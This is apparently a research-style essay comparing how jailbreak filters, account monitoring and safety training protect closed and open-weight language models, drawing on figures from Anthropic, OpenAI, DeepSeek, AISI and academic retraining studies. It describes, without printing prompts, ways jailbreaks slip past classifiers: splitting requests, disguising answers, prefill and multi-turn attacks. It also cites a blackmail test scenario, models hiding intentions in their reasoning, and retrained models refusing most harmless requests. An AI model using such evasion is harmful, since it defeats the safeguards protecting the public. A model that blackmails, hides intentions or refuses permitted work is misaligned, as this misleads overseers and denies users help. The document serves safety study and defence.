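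A staged release can also show the developer how people misuse a model while there is still time to change the release plans. Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer could offer fine-tuning through its own service first and watch what customers do. But malicious users who know the weights are coming can wait for them.

Other intermediate options would withhold part of the model from users. A developer could run some of the model's layers on its own servers, although attackers can often reconstruct a small missing part. It could also publish the model in encrypted form and remain the only one able to prepare inputs for it, but current methods can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters, and GLM-5.3 has 753 billion.

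## Measuring how much protection comes from the serving side

Researchers can directly measure what a developer's serving-side filters add by sending the same attacks to the same model with the filters on and then off. The weights are identical in both runs, so any difference in results comes from the serving side.

### The on-and-off test

To succeed against a filtered service, an attack must make the model comply and also get the exchange past the filters. The success rate for the whole system is therefore a product:

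$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{system}}=\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{model}}\times q$$

Among attacks that succeed against the bare model, $q$ is the share that also pass the filters. The first factor depends on training, and $q$ depends on the serving side.

Anthropic ran this test on its Constitutional Classifiers, a pair of filters for requests and replies about weapons. The company's announcement, Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that machine-generated jailbreaks succeeded 86 per cent of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet without classifiers and 4.4 per cent with them. The full paper, by Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), gives the same first figure and puts the second at less than 5 per cent. So

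$$q=\frac{0.044}{0.86}\approx 0.051$$

The model's own training stopped 14 per cent of the attacks, and the classifiers stopped about 95 per cent of the rest.

Training blocked few of the attacks partly because of how the researchers chose the prompts. They discarded any prompt that failed to get a harmful answer from a helpful-only model, which has had no training to refuse. A model with no safety training would therefore have given harmful answers to close to 100 per cent of the remaining prompts, and Claude's training reduced that to 86 per cent. Training would have accounted for much more of the protection on plain harmful requests. The researchers also set the classifiers' thresholds to catch as many of their own jailbreaks as possible within limits on false alarms, so $q$ may be higher for attacks from elsewhere.

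In a second test, Sharma and colleagues took a random tenth of the prompts that outside testers had written against an earlier prototype.

| Version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet | ASR | Share of the previous row's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only | About 16% | – |
| With safety training | About 14% | 88% |
| With safety training and input classifier | 2% | 14% |
| With safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% | 25% |

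Even the helpful-only model scored low, probably because testers had reworded many questions until the answers were no longer harmful. Safety training again removed only about an eighth of the successful attacks, and the two classifiers removed 96 per cent of the rest. But this prototype refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which is too much for a commercial product.

The table lacks results for a helpful-only model with both classifiers on. If that combination also scored 0.5 per cent, safety training would have added no protection beyond the classifiers. If it scored 4 per cent, safety training would have been stopping many of the attacks that the classifiers missed.

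### How the classifiers learn what to block

Training starts from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For example, it might permit recipes for mustard but forbid recipes for mustard gas. A helpful-only model generates requests covering the whole list, along with harmful and harmless answers. The researchers then translate and paraphrase these examples and rewrite some in the style of known jailbreaks. Another model generates new attacks. Harmless requests written by contractors help limit false alarms.

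The input classifier is a language model fine-tuned to judge the whole request. It also learns to block requests that try to set up a code for the reply. The output classifier has a harder job, because users see a reply while Claude is still writing it. After every token, it estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful. Its training minimises

$$\mathcal L=\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{text}}+\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathrm{BCE}\big(y,\;p(y=1\mid t_1,\dots,t_k)\big)$$

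where $t_1,\dots,t_T$ are the tokens of the reply and $y$ is 1 if the whole reply is harmful. BCE (binary cross-entropy) is a penalty that grows as the estimate moves away from the right answer. The first term keeps the classifier good at predicting ordinary text, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Because the sum covers every position, the classifier learns to recognise a harmful reply early, and the service can cut it off partway through.

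That last step can fail even when the classifier is right. During tests of the prototype, a programming error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply. One tester's report seemed to describe a universal jailbreak until the researchers found the bug.

The version that produced the 4.4 per cent figure added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, but this increase was not statistically significant. Refusals rose more on questions about chemistry.

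### When the multiplication misleads

The formula holds exactly for one fixed set of attacks, but $q$ is not a property of the filter alone. An attacker who meets a filter can switch to attacks that suit it better. Suppose that two attacks are available:

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Success against the bare model | 90% | 50% |
| Share of successes that pass the filter | 2% | 80% |
| Success against the filtered service | 1.8% | 40% |

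A tester who picks the best attack on the bare model and repeats it with the filter on will use A and conclude that the filter cuts success by a factor of 50. But a real attacker would use B once the filter is on, so the success rate of the best available attack falls only from 90 to 40 per cent, a factor of a little over two.

A fairer test lets attackers develop new attacks with the filters on. Anthropic did this with its prototype, offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The 183 active participants together spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and none got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions with one method. Many of the best attempts exploited the grading instead, by rewording the question until it was almost harmless or by drawing out a very long reply that happened to contain some of the expected terms.

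A week-long public demonstration in February 2025, this time with classifiers for chemical weapons content, went less well for the defence. The 339 people who passed at least one of its eight questions spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four people did after that, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic points out that it left the classifiers unchanged all week, and that a grading program told participants when an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker would struggle to judge.

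Repeated tries raise the success rate here too. Twenty independent tries at 4.4 per cent each would succeed at least once 59 per cent of the time. But a classifier tends to give similar text similar scores, so resending the same prompt probably helps less than rewording it.

Turning off the classifiers leaves other serving-side protections in place. For example, Anthropic has withdrawn prefilling, and that restriction would protect the model whether the classifiers were on or off. Comparing the two runs would therefore overstate how much protection comes from training.

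### What the later version changed

By January 2026 Anthropic had found two general weaknesses in the original design. Some attacks split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces, and others got the model to disguise its answer so that only someone who knew the request would understand it. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the separate filters with an exchange classifier, which judges the reply together with the request.

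This classifier was more expensive, so they put a cheaper one in front of it. A first stage that only passes suspicious exchanges on for a second look can afford many false alarms. In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the activations inside Claude itself:

$$p_t=\sigma(W^{\top}a_t+b)$$

Here $a_t$ is the list of activations at token $t$, $W$ and $b$ are numbers learned in training, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability. Claude computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. The probe sends about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a full classifier, and the system combines the two scores. The probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, so together they catch more than either does alone.

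A company could build a probe like this for an open-weight model it hosts, but not for a closed model it reaches only through an API, because the probe needs the model's activations.

Cunningham and colleagues paid outside testers to attack four designs. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

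| Design | Computing cost (last generation = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final design adds about 1 per cent to compute, compared with 23.7 per cent for the 2025 version.

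The gain in robustness is less certain. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12 per cent of the time. The designs also protected different Claude models, and the questions and rewards changed between tests. Expert testers outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the third design, but needed substantial effort and automated tools.

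Anthropic also reports that the refusal rate fell by 87 per cent, from 0.38 to 0.05 per cent. The 0.38 per cent figure comes from the 2025 paper, whose classifiers covered only chemical weapons. The drop is about a third when measured against the previous-generation system in the table. The third design refused even less often.

### DeepSeek's filter for R1

Developers of open-weight models can protect their own hosted services in the same way. The expanded version of *DeepSeek-R1*, which *Nature* published in 2025, describes the risk-control system on DeepSeek's official service. A program checks each user message against a list of sensitive keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the message and R1's answer to another model, DeepSeek-V3, along with eleven safety standards. If V3 finds a violation, the service withdraws the exchange.

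DeepSeek also ran its comparison of R1 and V3, on plain and jailbroken requests, with the system switched on.

| Model and request | Unsafe, filter off | Unsafe, filter on | $q$ | Rejected, filter off → on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, plain | 25.2% | 8.5% | 34% | 5.6% → 27.3% |
| R1, jailbreak | 85.9% | 4.3% | 5% | 1.9% → 87.3% |
| V3, plain | 17.6% | 5.3% | 30% | 8.1% → 25.4% |
| V3, jailbreak | 36.4% | 2.3% | 6% | 8.9% → 46.5% |

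Under jailbreaks, about one in twenty unsafe answers passed R1's filter, almost the same share as in Anthropic's test. When DeepSeek asked the questions plainly, a third passed, so R1 with its filter was safer under jailbreaks than without them. The filter probably caught more unsafe answers under jailbreaks because the templates are full of suspicious wording, which triggers the keyword check, and because the review prompt tells V3 to look for manipulation. V3 reviews only the exchanges that match the keyword list, so an attacker who avoided both the templates and the keywords might have succeeded much more often than 4.3 per cent of the time.

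The filter also hid most of the difference between the two models under attack, reducing it from nearly 50 percentage points to two. On HarmBench, the filter raised R1's safety score from 35.0, the lowest in DeepSeek's comparison, to 89.3, above Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1. A tester who used only the official service could have concluded that R1 was one of the safer models of its time.

The R1 download does not include the filter, so DeepSeek advises companies that offer the model to customers to build a similar system, and it publishes its review prompt for them to adapt. The table covers only harmful questions, so its high rejection rates do not measure how many harmless questions the filter would block.

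### How a host's filter distorts tests of the model

If a tester reaches an open-weight model through a hosted service, the results may reflect the host. In *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, Agarwal (2026) ran Moonshot's Kimi K3 both on Moonshot's own service, with its filter on, and on Together, a different host that ran the published weights without a filter.

Both set-ups, Moonshot's hosted service and the bare weights, received harmless prompts that sound dangerous and prompts that are unsafe. Through Moonshot, K3 appeared to refuse 70 per cent of the harmless prompts and 98 per cent of the unsafe ones. On the bare weights, it refused 4.0 per cent of the harmless prompts and 86.5 per cent of the unsafe ones. Most of Moonshot's apparent refusals of harmless prompts were empty replies from the filter. The downloadable model is well calibrated and less strict about harmful requests than the hosted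 service, whose results would make K3 look overcautious.

Filters can also make a model seem to know less than it does. Moonshot's filter returned nothing for 93.1 per cent of the questions on WMDP's biology test. In the same audit, a filter blocked 757 of the 1,273 biology questions sent to Claude Sonnet 4.6. The model got 65.1 per cent of the unblocked questions right, but its overall score was 26.4 per cent, barely better than guessing, because blocked questions counted as wrong.

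In Agarwal's audit, K3 also reasoned before answering on Moonshot's service but not on Together's. In another of the audit's tests, a fictional scenario that tempted the model to blackmail someone, K3 misbehaved in 4 per cent of runs through Moonshot and 22 to 26 per cent through Together. Either the filter or the reasoning could explain that gap. Separating their effects would take two more tests, one with reasoning but no filter and one with the filter but no reasoning. For the refusals, the empty replies make the filter the likely cause.

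Closed models also block harmless requests when the host filters cautiously. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin around forbidden topics for Fable 5 than for earlier models, accepting that more harmless requests would be blocked. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the filtering classifiers cut Fable 5's accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions from 93.18 to 55.56 per cent.

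### Monitoring, bans and patches

Filters check one exchange at a time, but a host can also monitor an account over days or weeks. Attack success rates don't measure the effect of this monitoring. A jailbreak that works on the hundredth try counts as a success even if the host would have closed the account after the tenth.

In Agarwal's audit, OpenAI's models gave normal answers to nearly all of the biology questions sent on 6 and 8 August, but OpenAI then revoked the API key for prohibited biological use. A study that looked only at individual replies would have found almost no safeguard. The ban also stopped a legitimate auditor, so monitoring can produce false alarms too.

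The records let a host investigate claims after the fact. SecurityWeek reports that when a researcher announced a jailbreak of Fable 5, Anthropic concluded that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only general public information. Anthropic also reviewed recent usage and found no sign that anyone had obtained dangerous material this way, though outsiders cannot check that conclusion.

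A host can also patch a weakness for every user at once. AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from verifying the final version, according to The Decoder. For GPT-5.6, AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch. OpenAI reproduced the reported attacks and blocked them, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones, according to the security company Penligent's summary of OpenAI's system card.

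Patching therefore stops known attacks and forces attackers to find new ones, but the old attacks still work on downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

### How long a universal jailbreak takes to find

Determined experts can usually jailbreak a system, so the time they need can be more informative than whether they succeed. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that its testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they had tested. For two leading systems released six months apart, the time needed to get answers about biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long. The testers used an attack that was already public on the earlier system but had to invent one for the later system.

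Progress against jailbreaks depended heavily on the topic. *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies's talk on AISI's testing, describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak on biological misuse but about ten minutes on other harmful requests. General safety training should protect many topics, while biology classifiers protect only one, so this difference suggests that the extra protection comes from the serving side. But developers can also aim extra training at biology, and AISI credits both methods for the improvement.

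More capable models were not reliably harder to jailbreak. In data from a public attack competition, AISI found that scores on a science test accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness. AISI attributes the differences mainly to how much effort companies put into their defences. Attackers jailbroke open-weight models very quickly, taking about as long as they did with the less well defended closed services.

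Hours of expert time are a rough measure, as Davies acknowledges. Testers improve and learn from earlier systems. The GPT-5.5 jailbreak took six hours in 2026, slightly less than the biological jailbreak of the earlier system. But the GPT-5.5 jailbreak concerned hacking, so the comparison is not evidence that defences have stopped improving.

Protection also depends on the type of attack. FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol among 1,500 combinations of known techniques. It left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses, because they cost too much to run at that scale. AISI's experts could adapt their attacks, and OpenAI had time to patch GPT-5.5 before FAR.AI tested it, so the two results are compatible. They suggest that the best services now resist ready-made attacks better than they resist skilled attackers.

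### When the strongest attacks pass the filter

Defenders once had some reason to hope that attacks complicated enough to get past a classifier would also confuse the model. In tests by Cunningham and colleagues, Claude Opus 4's score on a hard science test fell from 74.2 per cent to 32.3 and 49 per cent under two attacks that disguised the request and the reply.

Newer models seem to lose less of their capability when jailbroken. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study published in May, tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models. On average, Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1 per cent of its benchmark performance, while Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting lost only 7.7 per cent. More capable models were better at following a jailbreak's complicated instructions while still answering the question.

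The strongest attack on Anthropic's deployed classifiers reduced Opus 4.6's performance by only 2 per cent. Between 92 and 100 per cent of the exchanges passed the classifier, depending on which of three protected models the researchers attacked. In the notation above, $q$ was about 0.05 for the ready-made attacks of 2025 but may be close to 1 for this one.

Those figures come from only 25 harmful biology prompts, so 92 per cent means 23 of them. The researchers counted an exchange as passing if the classifier did not block it, which could include exchanges where Claude itself had refused. Jailbreaks may also reduce performance more on long tasks, since a selection of them caused an average loss of 40 per cent in a preliminary test on one agent task. However, the cyber jailbreaks that AISI found for GPT-5.6 reportedly worked on long tasks with little loss of performance. Zhu and colleagues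 recommend that developers stop relying on jailbreaks to make a model less capable when they argue that it is safe to release.

Developing an attack this strong takes many attempts against the live service, which gives the host a chance to notice them and close the account. If the host misses them, the model's own refusals are the only remaining protection.

### How robust a closed model is without its filters

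The attack success rate against the bare model is therefore the figure most needed to judge a closed developer's training. OpenAI published a figure of this kind for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests on OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI lists the result under the model layer of its safeguards and attributes it to new training techniques.

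The share of requests that the model did not refuse fell from 41 to 8.5 per cent. This is much better evidence that training works than Anthropic's 2025 test, in which training stopped only 14 per cent of attacks. The two tests used different attacks and topics, though, and Anthropic had selected its prompts to be hard.

If a filter let through 5 per cent of the attacks that got past either model, the system's attack success rate would be at most 2.1 per cent for Sol and 0.4 per cent for Astra, both low enough that customers would rarely notice a difference. If an attacker found a way to get past the filter 92 per cent of the time, the rates would be up to 38 and 8 per cent, so better training would matter most when the filter failed.

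OpenAI compared two of its own models, so its results measure progress at one company, not the gap between them and open-weight models. Running the same tests on GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 without filters would measure that gap. Anthropic could also send the same attacks to Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which share one model, as their predecessors did. That would show how much Fable's extra protection adds, although Mythos has some safeguards of its own.

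Astra also has a safeguard that depends on both the model and the service. OpenAI trained the model to adjust its behaviour for users the company has flagged as potentially high risk, which it identifies by monitoring accounts. If OpenAI published the weights, they would still contain this trained behaviour, but whoever ran the model would control whether any user was flagged.

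## Whether published safety training reaches open-weight models

OpenAI credits new training techniques for GPT-6 Astra's stronger refusals. Users of open-weight models benefit from such techniques only if other developers learn them or OpenAI uses them in an open-weight model.

### Tracing a method from paper to model

The evidence that a safety method has spread to an open-weight model is good if the method was published in enough detail to copy, the model's developer has documented using it, and the model resists the attacks it was meant to stop more successfully than similar models trained without it.

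The last condition is the hardest to check, because a new model usually differs from older ones in many ways. Knowing in advance which attacks the method should stop makes the check easier. For example, training a model to recognize disguised requests should make disguises less successful but should not make the weights harder to edit. Missing documentation is only weak evidence that a developer didn't use a method, since developers may use one without reporting it.

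| Method | Published | Open-weight releases that report it | What it should resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference training | 2022–23 | Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 | Plain harmful requests |
| Constitutional AI | 2022 | Small research models | Plain harmful requests |
| Instruction hierarchy | 2024 | gpt-oss | Users overriding the host's instructions |
| Circuit breakers | 2024 | Research versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B | Any attack that gets the model to start a harmful answer |
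| Deliberative alignment | 2024 | gpt-oss | Disguised or encoded requests |

### Preference training and constitutional AI

In the original form of preference training, RLHF, people compare pairs of answers to the same request. The developer trains a reward model to predict their choices, then uses reinforcement learning to make the language model write answers that the reward model scores highly. A simpler version called direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the reward model. For a request $x$ with a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, it minimises

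$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Here $\pi_0$ gives the model's probabilities before training, and $\pi_\theta$ gives them during training. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how far the model can move from its starting point. In safety training, $y_w$ is usually a refusal and $y_l$ a harmful answer, so the loss falls as the refusal becomes more likely relative to the harmful answer.

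Almost all developers now use preference training. *MCP Safety Training* (2025) lists DPO for Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, and RLHF for Google's Gemma 2. Yet Cisco's team jailbroke the largest Llama 3.1 model on 48 of 50 requests. Developers of closed models use preference training too, so its use alone cannot explain why the best closed models are more robust. Better preference data might explain the difference, but developers seldom publish their data.

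Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, replaces most human judgments about harm with a list of written principles. The model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer against one of the principles and rewrites it. The developer then fine-tunes the model on the rewritten answers. Next, an AI model compares pairs of answers using the principles, and reinforcement learning uses its choices instead of human preferences.

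Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, applied this recipe to Mistral 7B in 2024, which shows that others can copy it. Anthropic has the most experience with the method but has not released the weights of any Claude model, so researchers cannot test the method on an open model from Anthropic.

### Teaching a model the policy itself

RLHF and constitutional AI use written rules only to produce training labels, so the model has to infer the rules from examples. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that teaches the model the text of the rules and how to reason about them.

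OpenAI starts with a reasoning model that it has trained to be helpful, without any safety data. It gives the model a request $x_i$ along with the relevant policy text $s_i$, and the model writes out its reasoning $c_i$ and an answer $y_i$. A reward model that can see the policy filters out poor examples. OpenAI then removes the policy from the prompt and fine-tunes the model on what remains:

$$\max_\theta\sum_i\log p_\theta(c_i,y_i\mid x_i),\qquad (c_i,y_i)\sim p_0(\cdot\mid s_i,x_i)$$

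The model is given the policy when it writes the training examples but not when it is trained on them, so to reproduce the reasoning it has to learn what the policy contains and when it applies. Reinforcement learning follows, again with a reward model that is given the policy.

OpenAI illustrates the result with a user who asks, in a simple cipher, how to take untraceable payments so that the police cannot find him. In its reasoning, o1 decodes the message, detects the trick and goes through the policy, and it then refuses. A model that starts answering at once has less opportunity to detect such a trick. The method should therefore help most with disguised requests, and little when an attacker edits the weights or stops the model from reasoning.

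For GPT-5, OpenAI extended this method with safe-completion training, which teaches a model to help as fully as it safely can instead of just refusing. The documentation for gpt-oss, released in the same month, mentions only deliberative alignment and the instruction hierarchy. OpenAI may therefore have trained its open model without one of the safety methods it used for its closed flagship.

The instruction hierarchy determines whose instructions a model should follow when they conflict. In gpt-oss, the order from highest to lowest priority is system message, developer, user, the model's own earlier messages, and the output of tools such as a web browser. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI collected conversations in which messages from different roles conflicted and trained the models to follow the higher-ranking one.

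The instruction hierarchy trains gpt-oss to prioritize the system message over user messages, which protects a company that hosts the model from its own users. Someone who runs the model at home also writes the system message, so the hierarchy cannot protect the public from that person.

### How gpt-oss compares with o4-mini

gpt-oss is the clearest case of safety training passing from a closed developer to an open release, because OpenAI names the methods and compares the result with o4-mini, a closed model of similar ability. In the table, the first two rows are averages that give each category of request equal weight.

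| Test (share passed) | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder refusal test, 11 categories | 88.2% | 84.8% | 82.6% |
| Known jailbreaks, 4 categories | 98.6% | 97.3% | 98.2% |
| Keeping the system message secret | 83.2% | 88.1% | 99.3% |
| Not saying "access granted" without a secret condition | 78.0% | 63.9% | 91.7% |
| Not saying a phrase the system message forbids | 91.2% | 79.3% | 93.7% |
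| Protecting a password in the system message | 96.5% | 94.7% | 98.2% |

On the harder refusal test, which uses long conversations resembling real traffic, the larger gpt-oss model beat o4-mini in nine of the eleven categories and tied in one. It did worse only on violent wrongdoing, where it scored 81.7 per cent and o4-mini scored 84.5. OpenAI also ran an older test of plain requests, but its recent models do so well on it that the company plans to stop publishing the scores.

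The jailbreak scores are too close to rank the models. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card* gives o4-mini 96 per cent on StrongReject, the jailbreak test behind this row, while o4-mini's scores by category in the later model card range from 97.4 to 99.1. Changing the version of the test can evidently affect the scores as much as changing the model. Still, the open model did about as well as the closed one against known jailbreaks, as one would expect if the resistance came from training and OpenAI used the same training for both.

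The instruction hierarchy carried over less well. gpt-oss-120b revealed its system message in 16.8 per cent of tests, 24 times as often as o4-mini, and the smaller gpt-oss model was much worse than o4-mini at withholding a forbidden phrase. OpenAI does not know why. It points out that a company hosting gpt-oss may be less able to block a jailbreak by adding a warning to the system message.

OpenAI had no recent open-weight chat model trained without deliberative alignment, so there is no before-and-after comparison. The best evidence that the method protects gpt-oss comes from FAR.AI's prefill tests, in which the model lost most of its resistance when attackers made it skip its reasoning. *SafeChain* (2025) reports the opposite for the distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1. Giving the 7-billion-parameter version an empty reasoning stage raised its share of safe replies to plain harmful requests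 from 36.4 to 99.7 per cent. Reasoning seems to protect a model only if the developer has trained it to reason about safety.

Policy reasoning may also handle some attacks badly. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) argues that a model handling several complicated tasks at once may neglect the safety check, and that the instruction hierarchy does not help when none of the instructions openly conflict. Long conversations are another weak point. In Cisco's tests on gpt-oss-120b, single prompts succeeded 7.2 per cent of the time and attacks spread over several messages 61.2 per cent. For the smaller model, the rates were 14.2 and 79.6 per cent. Cisco did not test a closed model alongside them, so the results do not show whether o4-mini would have done better.

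OpenAI avoided training directly on the content of gpt-oss's reasoning because models trained that way can learn to hide their intentions while still misbehaving. The reasoning may therefore contain text that breaks OpenAI's safety standards, and OpenAI advises developers to filter it before showing it to users.

### Circuit breakers

The methods so far train a model to prefer certain answers. Circuit breakers, which Andy Zou and colleagues proposed in 2024, change the activations that would produce a harmful one. Let $h_0(x)$ be the original model's activations on a text $x$, and $h_\theta(x)$ those of the model in training. The method minimises a weighted sum of two terms:

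$$c_s\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos(h_\theta(x_{\text{harmful}}),\,h_0(x_{\text{harmful}}))\big)+c_r\,\lVert h_\theta(x_{\text{ordinary}})-h_0(x_{\text{ordinary}})\rVert$$

The cosine is 1 when two activations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, and ReLU turns negative values into zero. The first term therefore pushes the activations on harmful text away from their old direction, until the model can no longer continue the text sensibly. The second term keeps activations on ordinary text as they were. The weights $c_s$ and $c_r$ change during training.

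Circuit breakers act while the model is writing, so they should also work when an attacker has supplied the first words of the response. The researchers published versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with circuit breakers. The best sign of success in an independent comparison comes from tests by Sabbaghi and colleagues, where Cygnet, a related model, did well, although its filter may explain part of that result.

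OpenAI does not list circuit breakers among the methods it used for gpt-oss. Developers might hesitate to use them partly because the protection does not last under fine-tuning, as the *Deep Ignorance* experiments showed. That would matter less to a developer who only wanted to stop prompt attacks.

### Retraining R1 from outside

Academic groups have also used published ideas from OpenAI's deliberative alignment to make DeepSeek's distilled R1 models safer. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes two of the resulting datasets, SafeChain and STAR-1, as following a strategy similar to OpenAI's.

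To build SafeChain, researchers gave 50,000 jailbreak-style and harmless instructions to the 70-billion-parameter distilled model, which answered each five times. They kept an instruction only if Meta's Llama Guard judged all five answers safe, and included one of those answers in the dataset. This left 40,000 examples of reasoning and answers. For comparison, they made a second dataset that paired the same instructions with safe answers from GPT-3.5, a closed model, without reasoning.

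In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) followed OpenAI's recipe more closely. They wrote a policy for each of eight kinds of harm and gave the full R1 model about 41,000 harmful requests, each with the relevant policy. GPT-4o then scored R1's reasoning and answers for safety, use of the right rules and sound logic. Only 2,368 examples got full marks on all three, and the researchers cut these to 1,000 while keeping a mix of topics and sources.

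The next table shows the effect on the 7-billion-parameter distilled R1. In each range, the lower figure is from the SafeChain paper and the higher one is from Wang and colleagues, who trained their own copy.

| Training data | Examples | Safe replies, plain requests | Safe replies, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 36% | 50% |
| SafeChain | 40,000 | 53–65% | 61–69% |
| STAR-1 | 1,000 | 99% | 88% |
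| GPT-3.5's safe answers | 40,000 | 95% | 97% |

Training on GPT-3.5's answers gave the best results on jailbreaks but cut the model's score on a coding benchmark from 39.3 to 14.5 per cent. The instructions in this dataset and in SafeChain came from the same collection as the test jailbreaks, which probably improved the jailbreak results for both. Training on STAR-1 lowered the average score on five reasoning benchmarks from 60.4 to 57.4 per cent.

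STAR-1 provides evidence that gpt-oss cannot, because every comparison starts from the same model. When Wang and colleagues removed the reasoning from the training examples, the average safety score of the retrained 7-billion-parameter model fell from 93.3 to 79.2 per cent. Training on a thousand SafeChain examples, which include reasoning but cite no policies, gave a score of 67.1 per cent. Policy-based reasoning probably accounts for part of the difference between STAR-1 and SafeChain. But STAR-1 also used a stronger model to write its examples and filtered them more strictly, and the survey cites another study in which simple reasoning worked about as well.

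Retraining an 8-billion-parameter model on STAR-1 took only 45 minutes on eight GPUs. In a later comparison, *ThinkSafe* (2026), training on STAR-1 lowered the reasoning score of the 8-billion-parameter distilled R1 by 3.2 points, compared with 1.1 points in the original paper. ThinkSafe has each model write its own safety examples, which preserved reasoning better but left that model somewhat less safe than STAR-1 did.

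Often the larger drawback is that the model refuses harmless requests. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RealSafe-R1*, trained distilled models on 15,000 examples of R1 refusing harmful requests, a third of which were jailbreaks. They had first tried giving R1 written policies, but its reasoning sometimes got around them by assigning a request to a less restricted category. A developer who copies deliberative alignment therefore also needs a model that applies the policy faithfully.

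Their results depend heavily on model size. The harm score below runs from 0 to 1 and measures replies to PAIR, the attack in which another model keeps rewriting the prompt. The last column is the share of 250 harmless but dangerous-sounding requests that the model refused outright.

| Parameters | Harm score under PAIR | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.48 → 0.02 | 18.0% → 72.0% |
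| 7 billion | 0.61 → 0.11 | 8.4% → 88.8% |
| 8 billion | 0.71 → 0.25 | 6.8% → 35.6% |
| 14 billion | 0.72 → 0.15 | 4.8% → 23.6% |
| 32 billion | 0.73 → 0.27 | 4.8% → 18.8% |

One model refuses nearly nine in ten harmless requests, so it is hard to accept Zhang and colleagues' description of the increase in its refusals as slight. The two smallest models look very robust mostly because they refuse so much. The 32-billion-parameter model is better evidence for the training, with a much lower harm score, a smaller rise in unnecessary refusals and no overall loss on general benchmarks.

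STAR-1 had a milder form of the same problem. When its training data also included up to 915 harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, two models accepted 78.1 per cent of borderline harmless requests, up from 68.9 per cent, but their safety score fell from 94.0 to 90.3.

These projects suggest that much of R1's weakness came from how little safety training DeepSeek had given it, and *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* raised the same possibility. Small teams greatly improved the safety of its distilled versions with a few hours of computing, though none of the three retrained the full model. This retraining helps only people who want a safer model, since an attacker can download the original.

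### What Chinese developers disclose

DeepSeek's expanded report on R1 describes a safety reward model trained on 106,000 requests with answers labelled safe or unsafe. Moonshot's 2025 report on Kimi K2 describes an automated process in which one model rewrites harmful prompts to make Kimi comply and another judges whether it succeeded. Both companies reward safe answers, as in preference training, rather than teaching the model the text of a policy.

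Other developers disclose less about refusals. Alibaba's 2025 report on Qwen3 lists helpfulness, engagement and style as the aims of its preference training. Z.ai tested GLM-4.5 on SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about safety. A model can choose the safe option on such a test and still write a harmful answer when asked, so a good score is weak evidence of robust refusals.

Outside tests show gaps in what the later models refuse. In April 2026, researchers from several institutions, including the Anthropic Fellows Program and Brown University, compared Kimi K2.5 with GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. Nexairi's *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* reports that K2.5 had similar dual-use abilities to the two closed models but refused far fewer requests related to chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The researchers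 also fine-tuned K2.5 for less than $500 in computing. Kimi K3 later did better in some tests.

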